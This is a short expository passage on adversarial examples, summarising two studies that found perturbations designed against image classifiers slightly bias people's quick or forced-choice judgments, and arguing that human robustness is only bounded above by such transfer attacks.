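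### How far small perturbations influence people

The argument from human vision also assumes that people are robust, which Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They computed perturbations of up to 32/255 that fooled a group of networks, then showed people the perturbed pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations made people choose wrongly more often. The same perturbations had much less effect when turned upside down before being added, so the errors did not come simply from a noisier picture.

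In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness levels.

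Adversarial perturbations affect people much less than they affect networks. They make people slightly more likely to choose "cat" in a forced choice, but this doesn't mean that people mistake a vase for a cat. PGD at 8/255, by contrast, reduces an ordinary network's accuracy almost to zero. People are probably much more robust than today's classifiers.

Nobody can say how robust people are to adversarial attack, because every attack on them so far has been a transfer attack, designed against models and then shown to people. Researchers have no gradient for a human brain and cannot ask one person a hundred thousand questions about a single picture. Resistance to transfer attacks would be very weak evidence that a defended classifier is robust. Human accuracy under these attacks is likewise only an upper bound on accuracy under attacks designed directly against people.
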